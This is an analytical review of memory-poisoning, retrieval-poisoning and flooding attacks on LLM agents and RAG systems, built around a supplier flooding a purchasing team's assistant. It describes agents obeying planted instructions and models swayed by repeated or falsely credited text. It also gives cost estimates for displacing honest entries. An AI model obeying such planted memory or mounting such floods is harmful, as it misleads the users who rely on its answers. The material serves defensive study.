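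The last route is to publish a data set of ready-made embeddings that includes malicious vectors and wait for someone to download it. On three such data sets, the injected vectors made up 71–76% of the top ten results.

That route also best fits the researchers' experiments, in which they inserted lists of numbers directly and left the accompanying text for later. The purchasing team's assistant computes its own embeddings, so a supplier can choose only the words. To occupy the centre of a cluster, the supplier would need a text that the embedding model happens to place there.

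### From a position to a text

An attacker can craft a text whose embedding lands near a chosen position, at least when that position is the embedding of a known question. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) describes a method that optimises the end of a passage until the passage's embedding is very close to the question's. In a test on 50 questions from MS MARCO, a single passage crafted for each question consistently ranked first. An earlier method sometimes did worse than stuffing the passage with the question's words, mainly because the optimised tokens (the word fragments a model reads) changed when converted to text and back.

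*Hub-based memory poisoning*, a 2026 master's thesis by Root, avoids the problem by using text that already exists. The attacker has a copy of the conversations in an agent's memory and knows the memory's type and how it retrieves entries, but not what anyone will ask. The attack selects a few of those conversations that are closest to the memory's hubs. The agent then retrieves them for a wide range of unrelated questions, and they displace legitimate context.

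Root first tested this by inserting vectors directly, to find the upper limit of its effect, and then used real text under more realistic conditions. Root concludes in the thesis that the attack is an effective way to lower an agent's overall performance.

This is the placement study closest to memory flooding, because it concerns an agent's memory, the planted material is ordinary conversation, and the damage comes at least partly from displacement. But the attacker needs to read the stored conversations, which the purchasing team's supplier cannot do.

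Bland text may also be well placed by accident. A remark that mentions deliveries without saying anything specific might have an embedding near the middle of the delivery entries. A flood of such remarks would then waste fewer entries than the normal-curve example suggests. The eight bland entries that Ding and colleagues added to their travel-planning scenarios did little harm, but those entries were off the topic of the question, so they don't settle whether bland text on the topic would be well placed.

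### Aiming at one question

Research on poisoned retrieval started with attackers who know the question in advance. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) plants a handful of texts for each target question. One part of each text, which in the simplest version repeats the question, gets the text retrieved. The other part supports a false answer.

The planted texts were imperfectly targeted. One written for a question about Death Stars also came up for a question about how many seasons a Star Wars series ran, and others failed to reach the top k for their own question. In some cases the planted texts filled every slot, but the model still answered correctly because one of them happened to contain the right answer. A flood would be less likely to fail this way, since it only has to keep useful text out.

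*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that *PoisonedRAG* works only when its texts outnumber the correct ones among those fetched, so volume matters again after retrieval. The paper's own attack, CorruptRAG, uses one text per question and makes it persuasive enough to determine the answer even when correct texts outnumber it.

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, also used a single text, a "blocker" document that makes the system refuse to answer. It begins with the target question, which alone put it in the top five results more than 97% of the time. The rest is a string of tokens that the attacker improves by trial and error, querying the system and keeping changes that bring the response closer to a refusal. Six small open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, stopped answering 28–73% of the questions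 they had answered before.

One blocker document was enough, but writing it took about 5,000 queries, over an average of 160 rounds of 32 candidates each. When Shafran and colleagues reworded the question, only 2–16% of attempts still produced a refusal. Blockers made for one small model rarely worked on another, and on larger commercial models they succeeded at most 13% of the time.

Rewording the questions removed most of the blocker document's effect on the model but gave less protection against displacement. In all but one of the 18 settings, the system still fetched the blocker for 59–79% of the reworded questions, so it usually kept its slot. However, losing a single slot did little damage by itself. Shafran and colleagues checked whether losing one clean document could explain the refusals and found that it couldn't.

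*PoisonedRAG* achieves high success with a handful of texts on the original test collections, and *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) still describes it that way. But Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this success depends heavily on those collections. They ran 13 attacks on five collections, then on versions expanded with more texts containing the correct answers. The system fetched five texts per question and used GPT-4o-mini to answer.

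| Attack success on Natural Questions | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, two versions | 62–64% | 11–15% | 3–5% |
| Blocker documents, three versions | 59–87% | 1–5% | 1–4% |
| CorruptRAG, the version written to read like factual text | 88% | 50% | 20% |

In the original collection, most questions had only one correct text among the top five, so the planted texts had little competition. In the expanded collections, the planted texts lost some of those slots, even though they contained the question word for word. The retrieval score of the simpler *PoisonedRAG* version, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.96 to 0.48 and then to 0.19. How well a text is placed depends on what else is nearby, and repeating the question doesn't guarantee a slot when several legitimate texts closely answer it.

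### What placement costs

All 13 attacks in the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows either the exact question or the embedding model's internal parameters. An attacker who relies on volume needs to know only the topic, which is the best argument against the case for placement.

The earlier estimate of the filler an attacker needs, k divided by the share that outranks the honest entry, extends to both views. If p is that share and the attacker wants to cover R separate regions, the estimate becomes

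$$m \approx \frac{kR}{p}$$

entries. Knowledge raises p, and volume compensates when p is low. With k = 10:

| What the attacker knows and wants | R | p | Entries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact question, to bury one answer | 1 | near 100% | 10 |
| Only the topic, when the honest entry leads by two standard deviations | 1 | 2.3% | 440 |
| Only the topic, when it leads by three | 1 | 0.13% | 7,400 |
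| The centres of 3,000 clusters, to disrupt the whole store | 3,000 | near 100% | 30,000 |

The last row shows why "a few entries" is misleading when the target is a large store. Its figure of 30,000 is close to the roughly 26,000 vectors that Li and colleagues injected into Natural Questions. Those vectors captured only about half the slots, so assuming a p near 100% favors the attacker.

Some of this knowledge is easy to get. Many systems use the same few public embedding models, so an attacker may be able to guess which one. But a wrong guess is a serious problem for an attacker who injects vectors. Li and colleagues ran the same questions through two versions of the BGE model and found that only 48–64% of the top-ten results matched, while two versions of GTE had no matching results. Injecting ordinary text avoids this problem because the target's own model embeds it.

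Placement can also become less effective when the collection changes. When Li and colleagues enlarged HotpotQA by half with material from other collections, the injected vectors' share of the top ten fell to 33%. On MS MARCO, the same change reduced it by only about one percentage point.

Sometimes knowing the topic is enough to place a record well. The one-interaction attack by Tian and colleagues needed no access to the assistant's memory or embedding model, yet the planted record still came up for later questions on the topic. They at first assumed full access to the language model, but that access helps an attacker dictate the answer, which a flood doesn't need to do.

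The supplier in the running example is in a similar position. It has never seen the team's store, but it knows that someone will eventually ask whether it delivers on time, and there are few likely ways to word that question. A few dozen entries written around those wordings might bury the team's records as well as thousands of less targeted ones, though such a tight cluster may also be easier to spot. The supplier would need more entries than someone who knew the exact question, and its chances would depend on how many good records about late shipments the team already had.

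## The case that a large honest memory protects itself

The purchasing team has 20 entries about its supplier. If it had 2,000, a flood might hardly matter, because many honest entries would match any question about deliveries and an attacker would have to outrank them all. Sceptics add that researchers have tested some of the best-known attacks using nearly empty memory stores. The poisoning benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues gives them some support, since *PoisonedRAG* rarely succeeded once the collection held many more correct texts.

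### An attack tested on nearly empty stores

The sceptics' main experiment retests MINJA, an attack that Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. It targets agents whose users share one memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who can ask questions but can't edit the memory directly. The questions lead the agent to store records that misdirect later requests, so a doctor who asks about one patient may get another patient's data. Across three agents and four datasets, an average of 98.2% of attempts produced the intended record, and 76.8% of later questions about the targeted patient, drug, product or term triggered the attacker's reasoning.

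The health-records agent started with four honest records, and the other two agents started with none. Dong and colleagues then mixed the attack questions with 30 to 50 honest ones, none of which concerned the target. When someone later asked about the targeted patient, the attacker's records were practically the only ones about that patient. The researchers also submitted each attack question in several versions, and two of the three agents store everything they process, so the attacker's records may well have outnumbered the honest ones.

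In a further test, they varied the number of honest questions and kept the attack the same:

| Honest questions | Attack success, MIMIC-III (hospital records) | Attack success, eICU (intensive-care records) | Attack success, Webshop (online shopping) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.9% | 95.6% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 61.1% | 87.8% | 97.8% |
| 75 | 44.4% | 82.2% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 31.1% | 88.9% | 97.8% |

Quadrupling the honest material more than halved the success rate on MIMIC-III but barely changed it on the other two datasets. Dong and colleagues suggest that this is because MIMIC-III questions are short and similar from one patient to the next. An honest record about a different patient can then be close enough to the question to take a slot. On the other datasets, the extra records were too far from the question to take one.

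### Six honest memories

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) reran MINJA on a health-records agent and changed what was in its memory before the attack. The test question was how long one patient's last intensive care stay had lasted, and the attack was meant to make the agent look up a different patient.

With two attack questions and up to three memories fetched, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B when the memory store started empty. When the store held six honest memories, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%, respectively.

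The protection weakened when the agent fetched more memories. These runs used four attack questions:

| Memories fetched | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

In the last row, the store held ten records, four from the attack and six honest, so the agent was presumably fetching all of them. No record could be crowded out, yet the attack still worked less often than it had against an empty memory. Some of the protection must therefore have come from the model reading honest examples next to the false ones. That fits the Llama result with three memories fetched, where nearly every injection succeeded but the model never acted on one. With GPT-4o-mini, the honest memories also interfered earlier, and only about a quarter of injections succeeded.

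These large effects come from a very small experiment, which covered one pair of patients and one question, with 50 wordings of the attack. The main figure, 6.67%, is also a little uncertain, because it isn't a possible share of 50 runs and appears elsewhere in the text as 6%.

The agent also ranked memories by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A poisoned record contains a second patient number and an instruction, and each extra character adds to its distance. An embedding model compares meaning, so it might penalise the same record much less. Dong and colleagues used embeddings and found strong protection on only one of three datasets.

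Sunil and colleagues nevertheless extend their result to real health systems. They argue that these systems hold millions of records, so an attacker would need far more questions to have an effect and might be flagged for spamming. But nearly all of those records concern other patients. A hospital with ten million records may have three about the patient in question, so its store is effectively small for that patient.

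### The same arithmetic works for the flooder

The sceptics and the people who worry about volume both assume that the side with more relevant entries wins. If that is true, an attacker can win by adding entries. They disagree about which side is likely to have more.

Another result from Dong and colleagues suggests that entries compete in the same way whoever wrote them. They ran one attack, then a second on a different target in the same store. The first attack's records interfered with the second attack, whose success rate was about 6 to 20 percentage points lower than in a store with only honest records. The rate fell from 50% to 30% on MIMIC-III and from 86.7% to 70% on eICU.

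Dong and colleagues also found that attack records displaced honest ones. Their question-answering agent fetched five records at a time, and after an attack only about 3.2 of the five were honest, even for questions unrelated to the target. The agent's accuracy on those questions fell by an average of 10 percentage points. They think the shortage of honest examples was the likely cause, and accuracy improved when the agent fetched more records. This resembles the displacement a flood would cause, though the store was small and the attack records were designed for another purpose.

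Under the slot formula for equally matched entries, the number of entries an attacker needs rises in proportion to the honest store. To leave an average of one honest entry in ten slots, the attacker needs 180 entries against 20 honest ones, 1,800 against 200 and 18,000 against 2,000. At 600 entries per manual, 18,000 entries would take 30 manuals.

A larger store protects a particular fact only if more of its entries contain that fact. The next table uses the same invented setting, with ten slots and every entry equally likely to take one:

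| Honest entries | Of these, mention late shipments | Added by an attacker | Chance of fetching no mention of late shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 6 | 180 | 73% |
| 200 | 6 | 0 | 73% |
| 200 | 60 | 0 | 2.6% |
| 200 | 60 | 180 | 18% |
| 200 | 60 | 1,800 | 74% |

In the third row, the team has buried its own six complaints under 194 other honest notes. In practice, notes about late shipments would score higher than the others on a question about late shipments, so the real risk should be lower. But a large store of unrelated notes does not protect a fact that appears only a few times. The sceptics' case is strongest in the fourth and fifth rows, where the fact recurs throughout the store and a flood of 180 entries has fairly little effect.

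Some attack studies keep honest records in the majority by limiting how much an attacker can write. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, for instance, assumes that malicious records are a small fraction of the memory. This assumption is reasonable for studying a few harmful records, but it excludes flooding. Dong and colleagues point out that limits on each user may also fail, because several attackers can work together.

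### Longer histories

A larger and newer test of the sceptics' claim comes from Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*. They gave agents sequences of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and hid one malicious instruction in something an agent read during the first task. In one version, the agent's memory already held about 50 ordinary chat sessions, or roughly 500 messages. The test covered five memory systems:

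| Memory system | Runs in which the instruction reached memory | Later tasks for which the system fetched it | Runs in which the agent later obeyed it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-mem | 97.6% | 38.0% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5.3% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 45.2% |

All five systems fetched the instruction less often with the chat history than without it. Letta's rate fell the most, from 55.66% of later tasks to 7.94%. But four of the five agents still obeyed the instruction in some runs, and Memora's agent did so in nearly half.

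The sceptics can fairly cite this result, because ordinary honest history made a planted entry less visible. But it also suggests that flooding could work, since the chats hid a stored instruction even though they had little to do with the tasks. They would presumably hide a lone honest note about a late shipment in the same way. *MemoryDojo* plants one text per run, so it can't show what happens when the attacker supplies the 50 sessions.

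In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) planted many entries in a well-filled store. Their agent had a database of 3,000 entries and spent 300 rounds on tasks that exposed it to malicious web content, which left about 240 copies of the planted text in its memory. On later, unrelated tasks, these copies took about 23 of 50 retrieval slots, so 7–8% of the entries filled nearly half the slots. The copies were worded to match many kinds of question, so this is partly a result about placement, but the few thousand other entries still didn't keep them out.

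### Text that never reaches the store

Some memory designs might stop a flood by accident, because they don't save everything they receive. Mem0 saves only the facts it extracts, and in the version that *MemoryDojo* tested, a session with no new facts may add no entry. When the agents worked within a single type of task, Mem0 stored the malicious instruction in 60.75% of runs, while the other four systems stored it in about 98% or more. Rewriting the instruction to suit Mem0 raised that rate to 77.42%.

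Extraction can also limit what the memory system sees. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tried to plant false memories about users through documents that an assistant read. Either the assistant or a separate model decided what to save. The separate model saw the user's question and the assistant's reply but never the document, so it could save a planted claim only if the claim appeared in the reply. For false preferences and beliefs, using the separate model cut the rate of successful planting from 99.8% to 75.0% with GPT-5.5, and from 64.2% to 13.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

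The results depended heavily on which model extracted the memories. Given the same conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the false memory in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8%. The cautious models often saved nothing.

Bland filler should fare worse than these texts did, because it gives an extractor little to save. The supplier's 300-page manual might leave two or three facts instead of 600 entries. But that helps only if the manual goes through extraction, and the purchasing team's store instead splits documents and saves every piece. Extraction also doesn't stop filler that enters the store another way, and Mem0 did far worse than A-mem once *ER-MIA* had put its adversarial entries in the store.

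Merging duplicates is another possible obstacle. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) argue in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that simple deduplication would defeat the *Zombie Agents* attack, which relies on hundreds of stored copies, but they didn't test this. They also note that agents with long-term memory currently tend to keep every interaction.

Deduplication should work well against exact copies. To catch paraphrases, the system needs a rule for how similar two entries must be before it merges them, and a loose rule would also merge honest notes. Six reports of late shipments could become one, so a flood would have to displace only one entry instead of six.

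Filters that judge whether an entry is trustworthy can be far too strict or far too lenient. Sunil and colleagues tested one that scored each candidate memory before saving it. Running on GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, so no honest memory could build up. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of which were malicious.

Having many honest memories does little to keep an assistant from saving new false ones. Pulipaka and colleagues compared assistants with and without existing honest memories and found small differences for most models. The main exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro with the separate extracting model, whose rate of saving false preferences and beliefs rose from 19% to 39% with honest memories in place.

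### When a second model picks the entries

Pulipaka and colleagues also compared two ways of retrieving stored false memories. One was ordinary top-k retrieval, and the other was selection by a second language model, which had to pick the memories useful for answering the question. The false memories were either preferences and beliefs, such as liking a certain brand, or instructions for how the assistant should do tasks.

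| Selection method | Preference or belief, related question | Preference or belief, unrelated question | Task instruction, related question | Task instruction, unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | 90–95% | 3–8% | 94–98% | 13–19% |
| Top 15 by embedding | 97–99% | 34–44% | 100% | 99% |
| Top 5 by embedding | 90–92% | 3–6% | 100% | 98–99% |

Each figure is the share of fetches that included the false memory, and the ranges are across six assistants. The embedding tests used stores of 40 to 60 memories, so fetching 15 at random would include any given memory 25–38% of the time. The 34–44% for preferences on unrelated questions is not much above chance, while the 98–99% for task instructions is far above it, even with five slots. The second model's advantage is clearest there, although the comparison is a little uneven because the researchers enlarged the store only for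 the embedding tests.

This looks promising against low-signal content because the second model rated memories by their usefulness rather than their closeness to the question. But nobody has tried it on a flood, and in this study it let through at least 90% of false memories on the question's topic. Those memories, unlike low-signal ones, had substantive content.

Scale is a further difficulty. A model can read 60 memories, but reading 50,000 for every question would be slow and expensive. A system that size would probably use embeddings to draw up a shortlist first. A flood could then fill the shortlist and keep the honest entries from reaching the second model.

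### Flooding a memory without slots

Pulipaka and colleagues modelled one of their setups on ChatGPT, which they describe as placing all stored memories in the model's context. In that setup, a flood displaces nothing as long as everything fits, but the model may still fail to use the honest entries among hundreds of empty remarks.

Eventually the memory fills up, and the system has to drop or condense something. The simplest rule, as in *What Should an Agent Remember?*, is to delete the oldest text. In the *Zombie Agents* experiments, a memory that followed this rule lost ordinary planted instructions once enough new text had arrived. If the purchasing team's store held at most 500 entries and deleted the oldest first, a single manual on any subject, split into 600 entries, would replace everything in it.

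Rules that favour recent entries have a milder form of the same weakness. The filter that Sunil and colleagues tested lowers an entry's trust score as the entry ages and eventually stops fetching it. That should reduce the influence of old poisoned entries, but the team's complaints are up to two years old and the filler would be new. An attacker can also act just before the victim asks a question, as Dong and colleagues note about their own attack, which leaves no time for the trust score to fall.

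Summaries are harder to predict. In *Zombie Agents*, the attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent kept its raw history and 15% or less when it kept condensed lessons, apparently because condensing sometimes discarded the planted text as noise. Summarizing might likewise reduce 200 empty remarks to one line and leave the honest notes intact. But Dash and colleagues had considerable success repeating claims so that they would be treated as important when condensed, so a summary could also present routine chatter as the most important information about this supplier.

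Letta combines summaries with search, keeping a small core memory permanently in view and searching the rest. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the existing chat history affected what Letta promoted to this core, which would explain why the malicious instruction rarely stayed in view. If so, filler that arrives early could keep later honest notes out of the core.

Outsiders can't easily tell which of these rules a commercial assistant follows. Pulipaka and colleagues could only partly observe the companies' memory systems and reconstructed some settings from leaked or inferred prompts. They did not test deletion. Hermes's size limit is easier to check because its code is public.

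Deletion would make the damage much harder to undo. If the 180 filler entries have only displaced the six complaints, an administrator who finds the filler can remove it, and the complaints will return to their slots. If the store has deleted the complaints to make room, removing the filler won't restore them, and the team will need a backup.

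## Do assistants believe what is repeated most?

As long as nothing is deleted, a flood does harm only if it changes the assistant's answers. It can keep the entry that answers the question out of the fetched set, surround that entry with similar text that misleads the model, or tilt the fetched set so heavily to one side that the answer follows it. A single flood can do all three, which makes the effects hard to separate. When *ER-MIA* filled slots with garbled memories, answers got much worse, but the experiment couldn't show which effect was responsible.

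### When the needed entry is missing

The purchasing team's late-shipment records are private, so no language model could have learned about them in training. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) likewise tested models on information they couldn't have learned in training, using 1,900 questions about invented events. They gave four small open models up to five documents per question, each with enough information to answer it, and had another model grade the answers.

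| Documents provided | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| One document | 53.2% | 69.6% | 72.6% | 68.9% |
| Five copies of that document | 52.5% | 66.3% | 72.1% | 68.2% |
| Five paraphrases of it | 56.7% | 67.3% | 71.6% | 67.7% |
| Five different documents | 77.2% | 86.9% | 87.8% | 80.1% |

Without a document, the models almost never answered correctly. The grader counted refusals as wrong, so these figures don't distinguish a model that admitted it didn't know from one that made something up. That difference would matter to the new colleague, who is more likely to ask another question after reading "I found nothing about delivery times" than after reading "there is no record of problems".

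Losing only some of the honest entries also lowers accuracy. When copies of one document take the place of four different ones, the 8B model's score falls from 87.8% to 72.1%, even though every copy contains the answer. The different documents came from different genres, such as news, blogs and encyclopedia articles. To check whether they helped only because one of them happened to state the answer more plainly, Ross and colleagues looked at 252 questions whose documents never gave the answer in exact or nearly exact words. The 8B model still scored 64.7% with five different documents and 42.9% with five copies. A team is therefore worse off with only one of its six complaints still in view than with all six.

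The type of honest entry that survives also matters. Given a single document, the models answered correctly 80% of the time when it was an encyclopedia article and 53% when it was a social media post. A formal quality report may well serve the team better than a chat message about the same late pallet.

### When similar text gets in the way

Suppose an assistant retrieves ten memories, of which one records a late shipment and nine are bland remarks about deliveries. The model receives the record but still has to pick it out from the rest. In 2024, Cuconasu and colleagues divided irrelevant passages into random and distracting ones. According to *The Distracting Effect* (2025), they found that only the distracting passages lowered answer quality.

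*The Distracting Effect* also supports a later finding that strong retrievers return more distracting passages than weak ones, presumably because those passages match the question better. A better embedding model might therefore fetch more harmful filler, although it should also rank the genuine records higher. Researchers have deliberately written distracting passages that contain the question but not the answer, and a well-placed flood entry would look much the same.

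*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on four tasks. Longer inputs lowered performance even when the model could retrieve everything relevant and the input contained no distractions. Shortening the input recovered some of the loss. This effect should matter little when top-k retrieval adds only ten short notes, but it is a bigger concern for assistants that put their whole memory in context.

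There is less evidence about distraction than about missing facts, and it remains uncertain how much a few bland remarks would mislead a current model.

### From 30% to 77%

The remaining effect, a one-sided set of entries, needs filler that takes a side. Suppose a competitor wants the purchasing team to think badly of its supplier. Six of the 20 honest entries are unfavourable, or 30%. The competitor then gets 40 vague but unfavourable remarks into the store, so that 46 of 60 entries are unfavourable, or 77%. If every entry is equally likely to take a slot, the average top ten goes from 3 unfavourable entries to

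$$10 \times \frac{46}{60} \approx 7.7$$

About 6.7 of the ten slots now hold filler, and only one holds an honest complaint. The other 2.3 go to the 14 honest entries that are favourable or neutral, which used to fill seven slots.

The answer need not move as far as the entries do, because the model might not count each one equally:

| How the model treats the ten entries | Unfavourable share of what it counts |
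|---|---|
| No flood | 30% |
| Counts every entry equally | 77% |
| Counts all the filler as one source | about 46% |
| Ignores the filler | 30% |

A model that discounts duplicates would be in the third row, and one that recognises the filler as worthless would be in the last. Good judgement by the model can correct the skew, but it can't restore the entries that the filler displaced. The 30% in the last row is therefore based on about 3.3 honest entries instead of ten, and for roughly one question in three, those entries would include none of the six complaints.

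### Whether models discount copies

In most experiments where sources disagree, models give extra weight to repeated text. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event. They attributed one table to a government body and the other to a social media user. When each table appeared once, the models generally favoured the government's version. The researchers then added support for the other version in different ways:

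| Added support for the social media version | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| A second user's name on the same table | 6 points |
| A second copy of the table, from a different user | 34 points |
| A second copy of the table, from the same user | 30 points |

The points measure the change in an answer's probability, on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding a second supporter made little difference unless the text was repeated, and repeating the text worked almost as well with only one supporter. Whether the copy came from the same supporter or a second one, all 13 models ended up preferring the social media version.

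Telling the models to assess sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Retraining worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it cut one small model's repetition bias by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of its original source preferences.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found a similar effect with text from real web pages. Four models answered controversial yes-or-no questions and were then given up to ten documents that opposed their initial answer. They changed their answer on 63–68% of questions when the documents were different, and on 70–77% when the documents were paraphrases of a single one. Asking the models to reason step by step barely changed their answers.

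Repetition had less influence when models had already seen one document on each side. They changed their answers less often, and Llama 3.1 70B gave more weight to different documents than to paraphrases, although some smaller models still favored paraphrases. This suggests it matters whether a flood leaves one genuine entry among the memories the assistant retrieves or none.

Ross and colleagues found almost no benefit from copies, in apparent contradiction to both studies, perhaps because their documents didn't disagree with each other. Repetition can affect which of several competing claims an assistant believes, but it adds little when there is only one claim. On this reading, routine chatter about the supplier would do harm by pushing out complaints, while the competitor's unfavourable remarks would also become more convincing through repetition.

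How a system divides text into records can matter as much as how often the text appears. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small models the same 160 words as either one record or four. Splitting the words raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. The effect fell to between 0.6 and 13 points when both versions had the same number of slots and the same length, so much of it probably came from the extra labels and headers. A supplier's manual split into 600 entries may therefore carry more weight than it would as a single document, as well as taking more slots.

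Liu and colleagues also tested something close to a marketing campaign, using four texts in different styles that all restated one brief about a fictional product. Presenting these as four records instead of one moved three models 10 to 27 points toward the campaign's side, but moved Mistral-7B 4 points away from it. In a companion test with four independently sourced texts, splitting them into separate records raised their influence on Qwen3-8B by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the reverse order. Averages from experiments like these can hide large differences between models and between orders.

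Many of these tests make a model choose between fixed answers, which isn't how people normally use an assistant. So Liu and colleagues also let three models write a short reply. Adding copies of one text still moved the yes-or-no answer by 16 to 21 points.

Repeating a true statement could also work for the supplier's competitor. In one test from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), 200 questions each had two correct answers. One document supported the first answer, and between one and three supported the second. As the number supporting the second answer grew, standard methods running on Llama 3.3 70B left out the first more often. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) reports a comparable shift with whole collections. Every model tested, including larger and better-aligned ones, showed more gender bias when it fetched ten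 documents from a stereotyped collection, and less when the documents came from a collection that contradicted the stereotypes.

Most of these results come from open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and the strongest assistants of late 2026 may behave differently. Naphade found that larger models were generally harder to move from their initial beliefs. This resistance should help on public controversies, but it should help less on questions where the model has no initial belief, such as whether a user's supplier is punctual.

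### Whether models weigh sources

Early work suggested that models paid little attention to who had written a text. According to Ross and colleagues' summary, a 2024 study by Wan and colleagues found that models relied mainly on how relevant a passage was to the question and largely ignored signs of credibility.

Newer experiments that name the source find that models respond to it more strongly. Eleven of the 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested preferred both government bodies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models followed a false claim far more often when the prompt credited it to an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

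Models differ widely in this respect. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attached a wrong answer to a source and varied how reliable the prompt claimed that source was. The table shows how often each model followed the wrong answer:

| Model | Source described as 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
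| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma responded strongly to the reliability figures, while Qwen barely responded to them. The researchers made up these figures, and an attacker could do the same. Trusting credible-looking sources therefore makes a model safer only if the label comes from the memory system and not from the text.

If the purchasing team's store doesn't record who wrote each entry, the model can't take the source into account. In a related test by Schuster and colleagues, models normally preferred a claim with a named source to one without, but most switched to the unattributed claim when it appeared twice.

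### The Pravda network

The best-studied case of bulk publishing outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that copy and translate pro-Kremlin material. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read the sites, and The Decoder cites traffic data showing fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, called the tactic "LLM grooming" and explains in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that the sites were so unpleasant to use that their main audience appeared to be automated systems.

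The material did spread. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia articles, in notes that X users attach to posts, and in chatbot answers.

Studies disagree on how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots, asked about 15 false stories from the network, repeated them 33% of the time. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions to four chatbots, asking each question four times in each of two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support a false claim, while about 20 warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation.

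The wording of the questions goes a long way toward explaining who cited Pravda and when:

| Questions asked by Alyukov and colleagues | Answers | Answers that cited Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Three about claims that major media had widely debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Five taken from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Five about details too obscure for anyone to have debunked | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause was "data voids", topics on which reputable sources have published little. They argue that if bulk publishing had influenced the chatbots generally, Pravda links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. They also criticise NewsGuard for relying on obscure questions, not publishing its full question set, and counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

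The two audits also covered different chatbots, and without NewsGuard's full materials, nobody can work out how much each difference contributed to the gap between 5% and 33%. But the two sides agree more about the cause than their headlines suggest. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025), who co-wrote the NewsGuard report, also describes propaganda as exploiting gaps in online information.

Where there are almost no honest articles on a topic, one false article can reach the top results, and another thousand add little. Pravda's volume may still matter, because a network that publishes millions of articles will cover many topics that nobody else does. Its example would then be weaker evidence for flooding than it first appears, since there was little honest material on those topics to displace.

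### Audits from 2026

The results of later audits vary even more. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* reports that NewsGuard repeated its Pravda test in January 2026. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) summarises a study, published in July by the think tank Demos, of claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. The other two audits in the table are NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), carried out with NewsGuard, and GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

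| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, January (Pplware) | Five false stories linked to Pravda | Chatbots repeated them as true in half of cases |
| NPR, July | 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, each asked neutrally and with a false premise | Six chatbots debunked about three-quarters |
| Demos, July (InternetUA) | Claims from one sanctioned organisation, 3,000 answers from five models | About one in six supported the claims, and 52% refuted them |
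| GDI, October | Only topics with little or no mainstream coverage | Two models repeated the claims in 70% and 71% of answers |

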